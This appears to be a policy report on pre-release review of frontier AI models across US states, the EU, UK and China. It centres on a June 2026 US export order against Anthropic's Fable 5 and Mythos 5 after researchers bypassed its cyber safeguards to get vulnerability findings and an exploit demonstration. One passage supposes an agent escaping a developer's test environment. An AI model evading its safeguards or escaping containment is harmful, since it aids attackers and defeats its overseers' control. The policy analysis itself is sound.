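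Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, points out that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act. Money alone would not settle what that process should be. If someone asks an agent to book a flight, older tests would check only whether it booked the right one. The agent could pass despite making a huge mistake along the way, such as (to invent a case) sending the customer's passport details to the wrong company. To catch this, a tester has to check every step the agent took, which is far more work than checking the final result.

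### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government. They have enacted laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In these laws, a safety framework is a developer's own account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Like Biden's order, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and it puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A violation can cost a company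 up to $1 million.

New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reporting and creates an oversight office. The Illinois law, enacted in mid-2026, adds audits. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set with shared definitions. KPMG (2026) suggests that they could become a national standard in practice if Congress does not act.

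None of these laws requires a company to get approval before release. They mainly turn a company's promises into legal duties. If a company's framework commits it to withholding any model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, releasing such a model could be illegal in California. A company that promised only to "consider appropriate measures" would have much more freedom. The law therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to make the framework vague, although critics, customers and rival companies can notice the vagueness once the framework is published.

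State AI laws could also be overturned. In December 2025 Trump directed federal agencies to challenge them, and the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. If these challenges succeeded before Congress passed a replacement, developers would have even fewer binding duties.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies directly to general-purpose models, whatever they are used for. Since August 2025, developers that put a new model on the European market have had to keep technical documentation, give certain information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

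The Act adds further duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, one-tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

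As with infant formula in the United States, the AI developer has to notify the regulator but does not need its approval. Unlike a formula maker, though, the developer has no fixed waiting period, so it could notify the Commission and release the model before officials had finished reading the file.

The Commission has stronger powers after release. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the Italian authority that acted against ChatGPT, the Commission has powers written for general-purpose models, so it can address a danger such as help with cyberattacks without first finding a privacy violation.

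Pre-release review needs a basis for deciding when a risk is too high. A code of practice from 2025 explains how developers can meet their duties, but leaves them to define and justify their own levels of acceptable risk. This is sensible while the science is immature, because a fixed number chosen too early could be badly wrong. But two companies could find the same ability in their models and reach different conclusions about release.

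### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute works with leading developers to test frontier models before release. Levi and colleagues describe this as a more institutionalised government role than the American one, although developers still take part voluntarily. A comparison of budgets implies that the institute receives about $80 million a year.

No British law requires a developer to submit a frontier model to the institute, and the institute cannot stop a release. It depends on companies wanting its expertise, or at least not wanting to explain why they avoided it. This arrangement may work well while developers are few and fairly cooperative, but it offers little protection from a new company in a hurry, or from an established one that gives the testers access two days before launch.

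Under British data protection law, the regulator may expect a company to consult it before the company uses a model in a way that creates high risks for individuals. This gives officials some leverage, but as in Italy, the law covers personal data and not the model's other dangers.

### China

China is the main example of mandatory review. Since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China has had to complete a security assessment and a filing if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots. The local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, examines the application before passing it to the national office. The regulator reported that 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year.

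A 2024 technical document sets out what the company has to check. It lists 31 kinds of risk, including content that undermines state power, discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of people's rights. In one test, assessors put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. Two other sets of questions check that the model refuses what it should and that it does not refuse too much. An applicant can run all these tests itself before it applies, which it could not do with the NSA's classified benchmark.

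But the pass marks mostly concern what the model says. The tests would be much more likely to detect a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party than one that can break into a power station's computers. The political tests are also censorship, and a country that protects free expression should not copy them. Other countries could usefully copy the procedure, with its published tests, minimum scores and check for excessive refusals.

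The rules cover services for the public and exempt models that a company only develops or uses internally. They therefore don't cover some of the risks of AI agents, which can cause harm during training or testing, before release.

### The case for relying on existing laws

Some people would say that none of this matters much, because existing laws already cover the ways AI can hurt people. If a hospital buys AI software to read scans, medical device law applies. A bank that uses a model to reject loan applicants must still obey laws against discrimination, and a person who uses one to steal money commits fraud. The June order relies partly on existing laws too, since it directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting computer crimes that involve AI.

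This view has merit because the same model may be harmless when it drafts a wedding speech and dangerous when it controls a chemical plant, and chemical plant regulators know far more about what could go wrong in the second case. Reviewing the model once, before anyone knows how customers will use it, could produce a long report that helps none of them. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues more moderately that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers cannot and should not be expected to manage risk alone.

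Her version is persuasive, but the stronger claim that sector law leaves no gap is unconvincing. Sector law works through organisations that can lose a licence, such as hospitals, banks and factories. A criminal who uses a model to attack a water company has no regulator, and prosecution comes after the damage, if the police find the criminal. An agent that escapes from a developer's test environment is not being used in any sector. In both cases, the developer is the only party that officials could realistically check beforehand.

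Relying on old laws can also make a proper replacement more difficult over time. Each time the government stretches a law written for another industry, companies and officials organise their work around the result. Ramzanali and Lenhart call this problem "regulatory debt", by analogy with software that becomes harder to repair as programmers add quick fixes.

### Which gap exists where

| Jurisdiction | Power to require review before release | Route | Standard and staff |
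| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal government | No law written for it; officials have borrowed other powers | Voluntary testing that ends without a decision | Secret standard limited to cyber capabilities; weak civilian testing body |
| California, New York and Illinois | Can require disclosure, but not approval | Published frameworks and incident reports, with audits in Illinois | Companies mostly set their own limits |
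| European Union | Can impose duties before release, but not approval; can restrict or withdraw a model afterwards | Notification, documentation and later enforcement | General duties, with limits that developers propose |
| United Kingdom | None for frontier models as such | Voluntary testing | Well-funded testers, but no agreed pass mark |
| China | Yes, for public services | Security assessment and filing | Detailed for content, much weaker for dangerous abilities |

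The first gap in American review is that, under the June order, neither CAISI nor the NSA can lawfully order a company to wait for a review. More staff would improve CAISI's tests, and the NSA may be able to persuade most large developers to cooperate, but only Congress can create a clear power to make them wait, and it has not yet done so.

China's rules show that power alone would not be enough. An American agency that could block a release but had no public standard would have to make up its reasons case by case, which is what the Cato Institute fears. It would probably take Britain less time to pass a law requiring companies to submit their models than it would take the United States to build an institute as well equipped as Britain's. The EU's most urgent task is to decide, before it needs to use its new power, what evidence would justify withdrawing a model that millions of people already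 rely on.

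## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defence. The Commerce Department issued its order three days later.

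### From release to restoration

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also competes with it. After a report of the findings reached the government, officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

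The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to have a licence to export the models to any destination or provide them to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). A foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered foreign students in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. By midnight it had disabled both models for everyone, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

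| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Lutnick's letter arrives, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress ask Lutnick to explain the order |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models |
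| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The partial relief of 26 June covered certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed off. This makes some sense, because officials could approve a list of organisations by name but could not do the same for millions of ordinary users.

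Two things had changed by the end of June. Anthropic had trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic said the new classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did. The company had also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report significant bypasses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for government testing.

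Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but gave no details (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). When Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach unauthorised users (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the decision depended on the new classifier rather than the promises. Anthropic says government testers at CAISI found both its old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If so, the classifier may not have been the main reason for the decision.

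### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's account. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his claim that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated a bypass that made a cyber weapon operable. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. In his account, the export control was a last resort.

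Anthropic's own decisions help the government's case. The company had judged the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that if people could easily get around those safeguards, the public version might pose much the same danger. An official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, which might take a few weeks. A short suspension would make sense for that purpose.

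Hoefer observes that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof could mean acting too late. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off, but it could not retrieve attack code the model had already written for someone. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, also finds the government's case persuasive, because officials can stop the export first and settle the technical dispute afterwards.

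Anthropic disputes both the danger and the claim that it refused to cooperate. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the flaws found were minor and already known. It also said applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases. According to the think tank CEPA, Anthropic says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details, and never genuinely asked for its cooperation.

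The two accounts of the negotiations may be compatible. A company given 90 minutes and no details could honestly say it had no real chance to fix the problem, and officials could also be honest in saying it had declined to withdraw the model.

The technical disagreement is easier to test. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If this is right, the results in Amazon's report gave attackers almost nothing new.

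However, Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, and matching the examples in the report does not show what else the bypass could have unlocked. Anthropic says it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that the bypass unlocked some of these without reaching the dangerous abilities. An independent tester could check this by trying the same technique on much harder tasks.

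Anthropic has some outside support. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. The officials were anonymous, but they had less reason than Anthropic to play down the danger.

Whether the order was justified also depends on the standard used. Hoefer distinguishes between restricting a model because it gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere and restricting it because it has a dangerous ability at all. If Anthropic's account is right, neither standard would support an order against Fable 5 alone. Fable 5 should have stayed available under the first standard, and officials should have restricted GPT-5.5 too under the second.

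The first standard is usually better for a product already on sale, because removing one of several equivalent models does little to stop attackers. But applying it requires current knowledge of what models around the world can do, which Hoefer doubts agencies have. Anthropic, Amazon and other companies have since begun drafting a scale that would rate bypasses by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily others could find the technique.

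### What the shutdown cost

The order also took the models away from people who repair security flaws. Anthropic showed the Amazon research to Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert, who concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity". A group of security experts wrote to the government asking it to reverse the decision. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, explain it and check the repair, so safeguards that block all of this work also make the model less useful to them.

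This objection partly conflicts with Anthropic's main defence. If many other models could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, defenders could have used those models for the same work. Losing Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, was probably more serious. Its users were already trusted organisations, and it had fewer safeguards to bypass, so Amazon's finding gave officials little reason to restrict it.

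Officials may have had another reason for the order. Hoefer mentions a report that they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. If the report was true, stopping access to Mythos 5 for a few days while investigators checked who was using it would have been much easier to defend.

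Politicians in France and other countries called the order a "kill switch" that Washington could use against Europe. Christakis thinks they misread it, because Americans lost access too and the government seems to have wanted the model off for everyone. But he agrees that Europe depends on American AI. A hospital in Lyon that used Fable 5 to check its software lost it overnight, whatever the order's purpose, and could reasonably want a second supplier.

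### How the letter worked

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through detailed regulations, which include a public list of controlled items. Neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 was on the list as a model, so the department reached them in four steps:

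1. It used an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a stated item or transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without public comment.
2. As its authority for the letter, it cited 15 CFR 744.22(b). This regulation allows such a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia.
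3. It also cited 50 USC 4817(b)(1), a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.
4. It included deemed exports, so that giving the models to a foreign national in California counted as exporting them.

The department often uses these letters for chips, for example to stop a manufacturer from selling equipment to a particular Chinese customer. The letters are private and often precede broader public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. But the order against Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

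The order's breadth does not fit the cited regulation well. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for everyone, regardless of country or purpose.

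One possible defence of the order is that a ban limited to listed countries would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer could pretend to be a customer in Brazil. But the order had a similar weakness, since it did not stop an American from forwarding the model's answers to someone abroad.

The letter also avoided the review that the State, Defense and Energy departments give ordinary licence applications. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that an is-informed letter does not need their formal agreement (S&P Global (2026)). This saves time when a shipment is about to leave port, but it also means that fewer people have a chance to notice that an order is too broad.

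### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Suppose one Canadian works for Anthropic in San Francisco and handles Fable 5's weights, while two other Canadians are customers, one in Chicago and one in Toronto. The customers type questions and read the answers, and the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

Export law applies most clearly to a foreign employee with access to the model weights. The weights are the technology itself, and releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export. Rozenshtein considers this the best fit for export law, but he adds that restricting such employees could be counterproductive because it might exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

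For the customers, Rozenshtein partly defends the government by pointing to the model's answers. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and certain hacking tools are controlled. An answer that helped somebody build such a tool might therefore be an export, but an answer about cooking would not be. To justify blocking every question, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the two kinds of answer, so the legal argument depends partly on the disputed bypass.

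Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers, and identified no controlled item that the answers would help to build. To be a deemed export, access must also "release" the technology. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. A customer who asks Fable 5 for help with a spreadsheet never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

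The government could reply that customers can extract the technology by distillation, which means training another model on the original model's answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it, but sharing object code with a foreigner in the United States is still not a deemed export.

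This is a good argument about the existing law, but it is less reassuring about the risk. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models through distillation. If distillation is easier than recovering source code, Congress might have good reason to treat it differently.

For the customer in Toronto, the main difficulty is that BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that using software on a remote server, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. Companies still rely on these opinions. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring some remote access under export law. BIS had asked for the legislation. The Act had not become law by November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

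Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already has, so the bill does not prove that the order was unlawful. But together, the bill and the earlier opinions leave the government with a weak case for applying the order to ordinary customers. It had a much stronger case for applying the order to employees who could copy the weights.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

When Lutnick sent the letter, a published export control on model weights already existed, but the government was not enforcing it. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models. Companies were due to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it.

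That announcement did not legally end the rule, although some accounts, including Harvard Law Review's, treat it as having done so. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), published a month before the order against Anthropic, found that the rule remained in effect until the department completed a formal process to remove it. The department had told GAO, Congress's auditor, the same. BIS rescinded most of the rule, including the control on model weights, through a new rule that it published in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives that date as the effective date.

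Enforcing the Diffusion Rule would not have solved the problem in June, because Fable 5's customers never received its weights. But the rule was public and applied to every developer. After November, officials who want to restrict another model will have to write a new control or send another private letter. As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests publishing a temporary listing with technical thresholds, so that all developers can see which models the government is worried about.

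In the November rule, BIS also claims more power over remote access. The rule restricts exports of advanced chips to data centres that would let Chinese companies use large amounts of computing power remotely. WilmerHale considers this a significant exception to the bureau's earlier advice on cloud computing, and questions whether existing law supports all of it. The rule does at least apply to exports of physical chips, whereas nothing physical crossed a border with Fable 5.

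### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

A court could have settled some of these questions, but the order ended too soon. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform around Fable 5 and sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement (The Next Web (2026)). The company argued in its complaint that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026)).

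Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The case did not settle whether the order was legal. Short emergency measures will often end without a ruling, since a judge may need longer than 18 days just to hear both sides. A government could restrict a model for a few weeks, lift the restriction and later do the same to another company without having to defend its legal theory.

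On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same ability, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the order. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. They requested answers by 26 June, the day of the partial relief.

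Kessler answered some similar questions at a House hearing in July. He denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department and mentioned CAISI. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought highly even of the original safeguards. They may have reached that view only after the order, but the government has not explained the apparent difference between their view and the evaluation Kessler cited.

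Ami Bera, a Democrat, then asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the June executive order. Emil Michael at the Pentagon has given companies a similar warning.

### The order on the six-point checklist

| Question | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
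| Did the government state the trigger? | No | The letter cited legal powers but gave no specific danger |
| Did it show Anthropic its evidence? | Partly | Anthropic says it had only verbal evidence at first, though it reviewed the report it believed was the basis |
| Was the scope no wider than the hazard? | No | The order covered all foreign nationals, Anthropic's staff and a second model with vetted users |
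| Did the order expire on a fixed date? | No | It applied "until further notice" |
| Was there a quick, independent appeal? | No | A customer could sue, but the order ended before a ruling |
| Was there a defined way out? | Partly | Anthropic could apply for licences or negotiate, but had no published criteria to meet |

The government had good reason to keep the details of a working bypass from the public, but not from Anthropic, which needed them to repair the model.

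Some of the excess scope was also avoidable. Anthropic could not sort millions of customers by nationality in an evening, but it knew who its employees and Glasswing partners were. The 26 June letter used the same kind of licensing power to exempt Anthropic's foreign staff and selected partners. Lutnick could have included at least some of those exemptions in the first letter.

The order did worse on the checklist than Italy's action against ChatGPT, but Fable 5 was back after 19 days, about ten days sooner than ChatGPT. Anthropic had a team that could build a new classifier within two weeks, and it had already been working with several federal departments on the June executive order. A small developer without those contacts might have waited much longer, especially since it would not have known what to fix.

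### A missing route, or a dispute with one company?

Christakis attributes the order's strange form to the lack of a suitable law. According to the reporting he relies on, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, Americans included. Anthropic did not, and officials had no power similar to a product recall to force it to. The Defense Production Act is mainly about production, so it was poorly suited to taking a product off the market. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires the president to declare an emergency over a largely foreign threat, and its exemption for informational materials might cover a model's answers.

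Officials had no law about dangerous models, so they used export control, the only power ready for immediate use. Because export control distinguishes foreigners from Americans, the order excluded a French engineer protecting a power station but, at least on paper, allowed an American criminal to keep using the model. Officials probably did not want that result.

But the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American company. In June, Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that expelling Anthropic from the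 Pentagon had been "the right move".

The R Street Institute sees the order as selective punishment of a disfavoured company. Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, but that model stayed on sale. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which is evidence against a purely personal motive. OpenAI agreed to start with a small group of trusted partners and received no export order. This suggests that officials also worried about other companies' models and issued orders only when a company did not cooperate. The comparison is imperfect because the government asked OpenAI to limit a coming launch, but asked Anthropic to withdraw a product customers were already using.

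The lack of a review route explains the nationality test and probably the worldwide shutdown, but not why officials allowed so little time, disclosed so little to Anthropic or included its staff and vetted partners in the order. Either panic or hostility could account for those choices. The government could best help settle the matter by answering the House members' question about whether it had tested other developers' models against the same standard. If it had, and only Fable 5 had failed, the suspicion of targeting would be much weaker.

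## Designing a review route for frontier AI models

No federal law requires anyone to evaluate a frontier model's risks before release, according to the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published on 4 December 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Several members of Congress and AI companies have proposed ways to change this. Some proposals would make a developer wait for testing before releasing a model, while others would let the developer release it but give officials a clearer power to stop it afterwards.

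The American AI Security Act would create a waiting period. Its sponsors, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, want the NSA to examine powerful models before release. Curi (2026), in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, reports that Warner's Secure AI Development Act would also require government testing before deployment. An earlier bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department do the testing. The Future of Life Institute wants independent tests before a company uses or deploys a model, and a ban on the most dangerous systems.

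The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte, would have developers publish a safety report at release and licensed private firms check the largest developers at least twice a year. The House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu, would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after a serious incident. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a bill written by Anthropic.

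| Proposal | Check before release? | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American AI Security Act | Yes, by the NSA | Introduced on 10 November; with two House committees |
| Secure AI Development Act | Yes, with NSA access | Introduced in the Senate |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, by the Energy Department | Introduced in 2025 |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Yes, by independent testers | Published by an advocacy group |
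| FRONTIER Act | Report only | Before the House, with 11 co-sponsors in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Introduced on 23 July |
| Anthropic's draft | Developer's own tests and a public report | Early private draft in November |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain while a Republican is president. The design choices will probably still matter even if the current bills lapse.

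### Which models to cover

Nobody can fully examine every chatbot, so a review route needs a simple test to decide which models to review. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold as California, 10^26 calculations. The Commerce Department could raise this figure but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it. It might also not cover a small model trained on a larger one's answers, because the bill counts only the computing power that went into the model itself and any earlier model it modifies.

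The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at current prices. As computing gets cheaper, a model as powerful as today's could fall below that threshold, although the homeland security secretary would update the definition every year.

Warner's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) uses ability instead. It covers models that perform well, or could after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten national security or public health. Ability is closer to what matters, but a developer may not know whether its model needs a test without testing it first. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action* recommended several thresholds, any one of which would bring a model under scrutiny. In practice, high spending or computing power could trigger a short screening test, and a worrying result could trigger the full review.

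Company size is a poorer guide to risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, outside verifiers examine only developers that have both had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue would therefore avoid the verifiers, however capable its models were. Anthropic's framework, as Baker Botts describes it, would cover developers of very large models once either their annual AI revenue passes $500 million or their annual spending on AI research passes $1 billion.

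### Who does the testing

The NSA has classified knowledge of cyberattacks and staff cleared to see it. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. However, the NSA also collects foreign intelligence, so it may want to exploit a software flaw that a model finds rather than have it fixed. The agency also publishes little, and its expertise in biology is less obvious.

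It would also receive valuable files. Warner's bill would make developers give the NSA their model weights and technical details at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Testing the model on the developer's own servers whenever possible would leave fewer copies for a foreign spy to steal.

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) doubts that government agencies can hire enough people who understand these systems. He also rejects letting companies evaluate their own models. Private testers could do the work instead, but he points out that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the credit rating agencies that gave top grades to their shaky securities. He prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested products against independent standards.

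The FRONTIER Act includes safeguards against this risk of capture. Verifiers would have to hold a licence, disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. Commerce would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended a suitable fix. But the developer would choose and pay its verifier. The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which would remove one of the usual reasons to be careful.

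The authority would do better to assign the verifier and pay it from a fee on all large developers. Government staff could then concentrate on tests that need classified information. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body, and separation between developers and their verifiers would matter there too.

The start date is another weakness. A developer's duty to hire a verifier begins up to a year after Commerce first licenses one with room for clients, so the duty would never begin if Commerce never licensed one.

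### How long, and what happens if the reviewer is late

Gottheimer's bill gives the NSA 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. That is much shorter than the FDA's 150-day goal for a new kind of device, but frontier models may be out of date within months. The 30 days should start only when the reviewers have working access and a complete file. Otherwise a company could use up the time by answering questions slowly.

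If the government does not complete the process in time, the developer may release the model. The 1938 drug law had a similar default, which gave Kelsey 60 days to find an objection to thalidomide. Congress abandoned that approach for drugs in 1962 but adopted something similar for industrial chemicals in 1976. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical but did not have to test it first, and could usually start production if the agency did nothing. The GAO reported in 2005 that only about 15% of notices included any health or safety test data, so EPA reviewers often had little basis for an objection.

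In 2016 Congress reversed the default for new chemicals, so production can't start until the EPA reaches a decision. If the EPA is late, it refunds the company's fee, but the company still has to wait. The GAO found that between 2017 and 2022 the EPA typically met its 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time. The stricter default protected the public from unreviewed chemicals, but the agency did not have enough staff to finish reviews on time.

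The same choice would affect AI. Suppose the NSA can finish 18 reviews a year, one every 20 days, and developers submit 24 models. If models must wait for review, six will be in the queue after a year, and the next developer will wait about four months for its review to begin. If models may go on sale when their reviews are late, about a quarter will be released unreviewed. More testers would solve either problem, but changing the default would only change who is harmed.

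The default should therefore depend on how easily the developer can undo the release. If the reviewer misses the deadline for a model that stays on the developer's servers, the developer could offer it to identified business customers while the review continues. A developer that plans to publish the weights should have to wait for an answer, because it cannot withdraw them later. In either case, the reviewer should have to explain the delay to Congress, so that a shortage of staff becomes visible.

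### What testing can show

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine approval regulation, in which a government decides whether to license a product based at least partly on the results of required experiments. They doubt that a simple version would suit frontier AI, because the product is hard to define, people know little about the possible harms, which may spread, and several companies may shape the final system. But they think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could make approval more practical.

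The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, is more optimistic about borrowing from the FDA. Its *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends checks throughout a model's development and use, with the developer responsible for showing that the model is safe. Repeated checks answer part of Carpenter and Ezell's objection, since a model that changes often needs more than one examination. But the reviewer would still need to know what result would establish safety.

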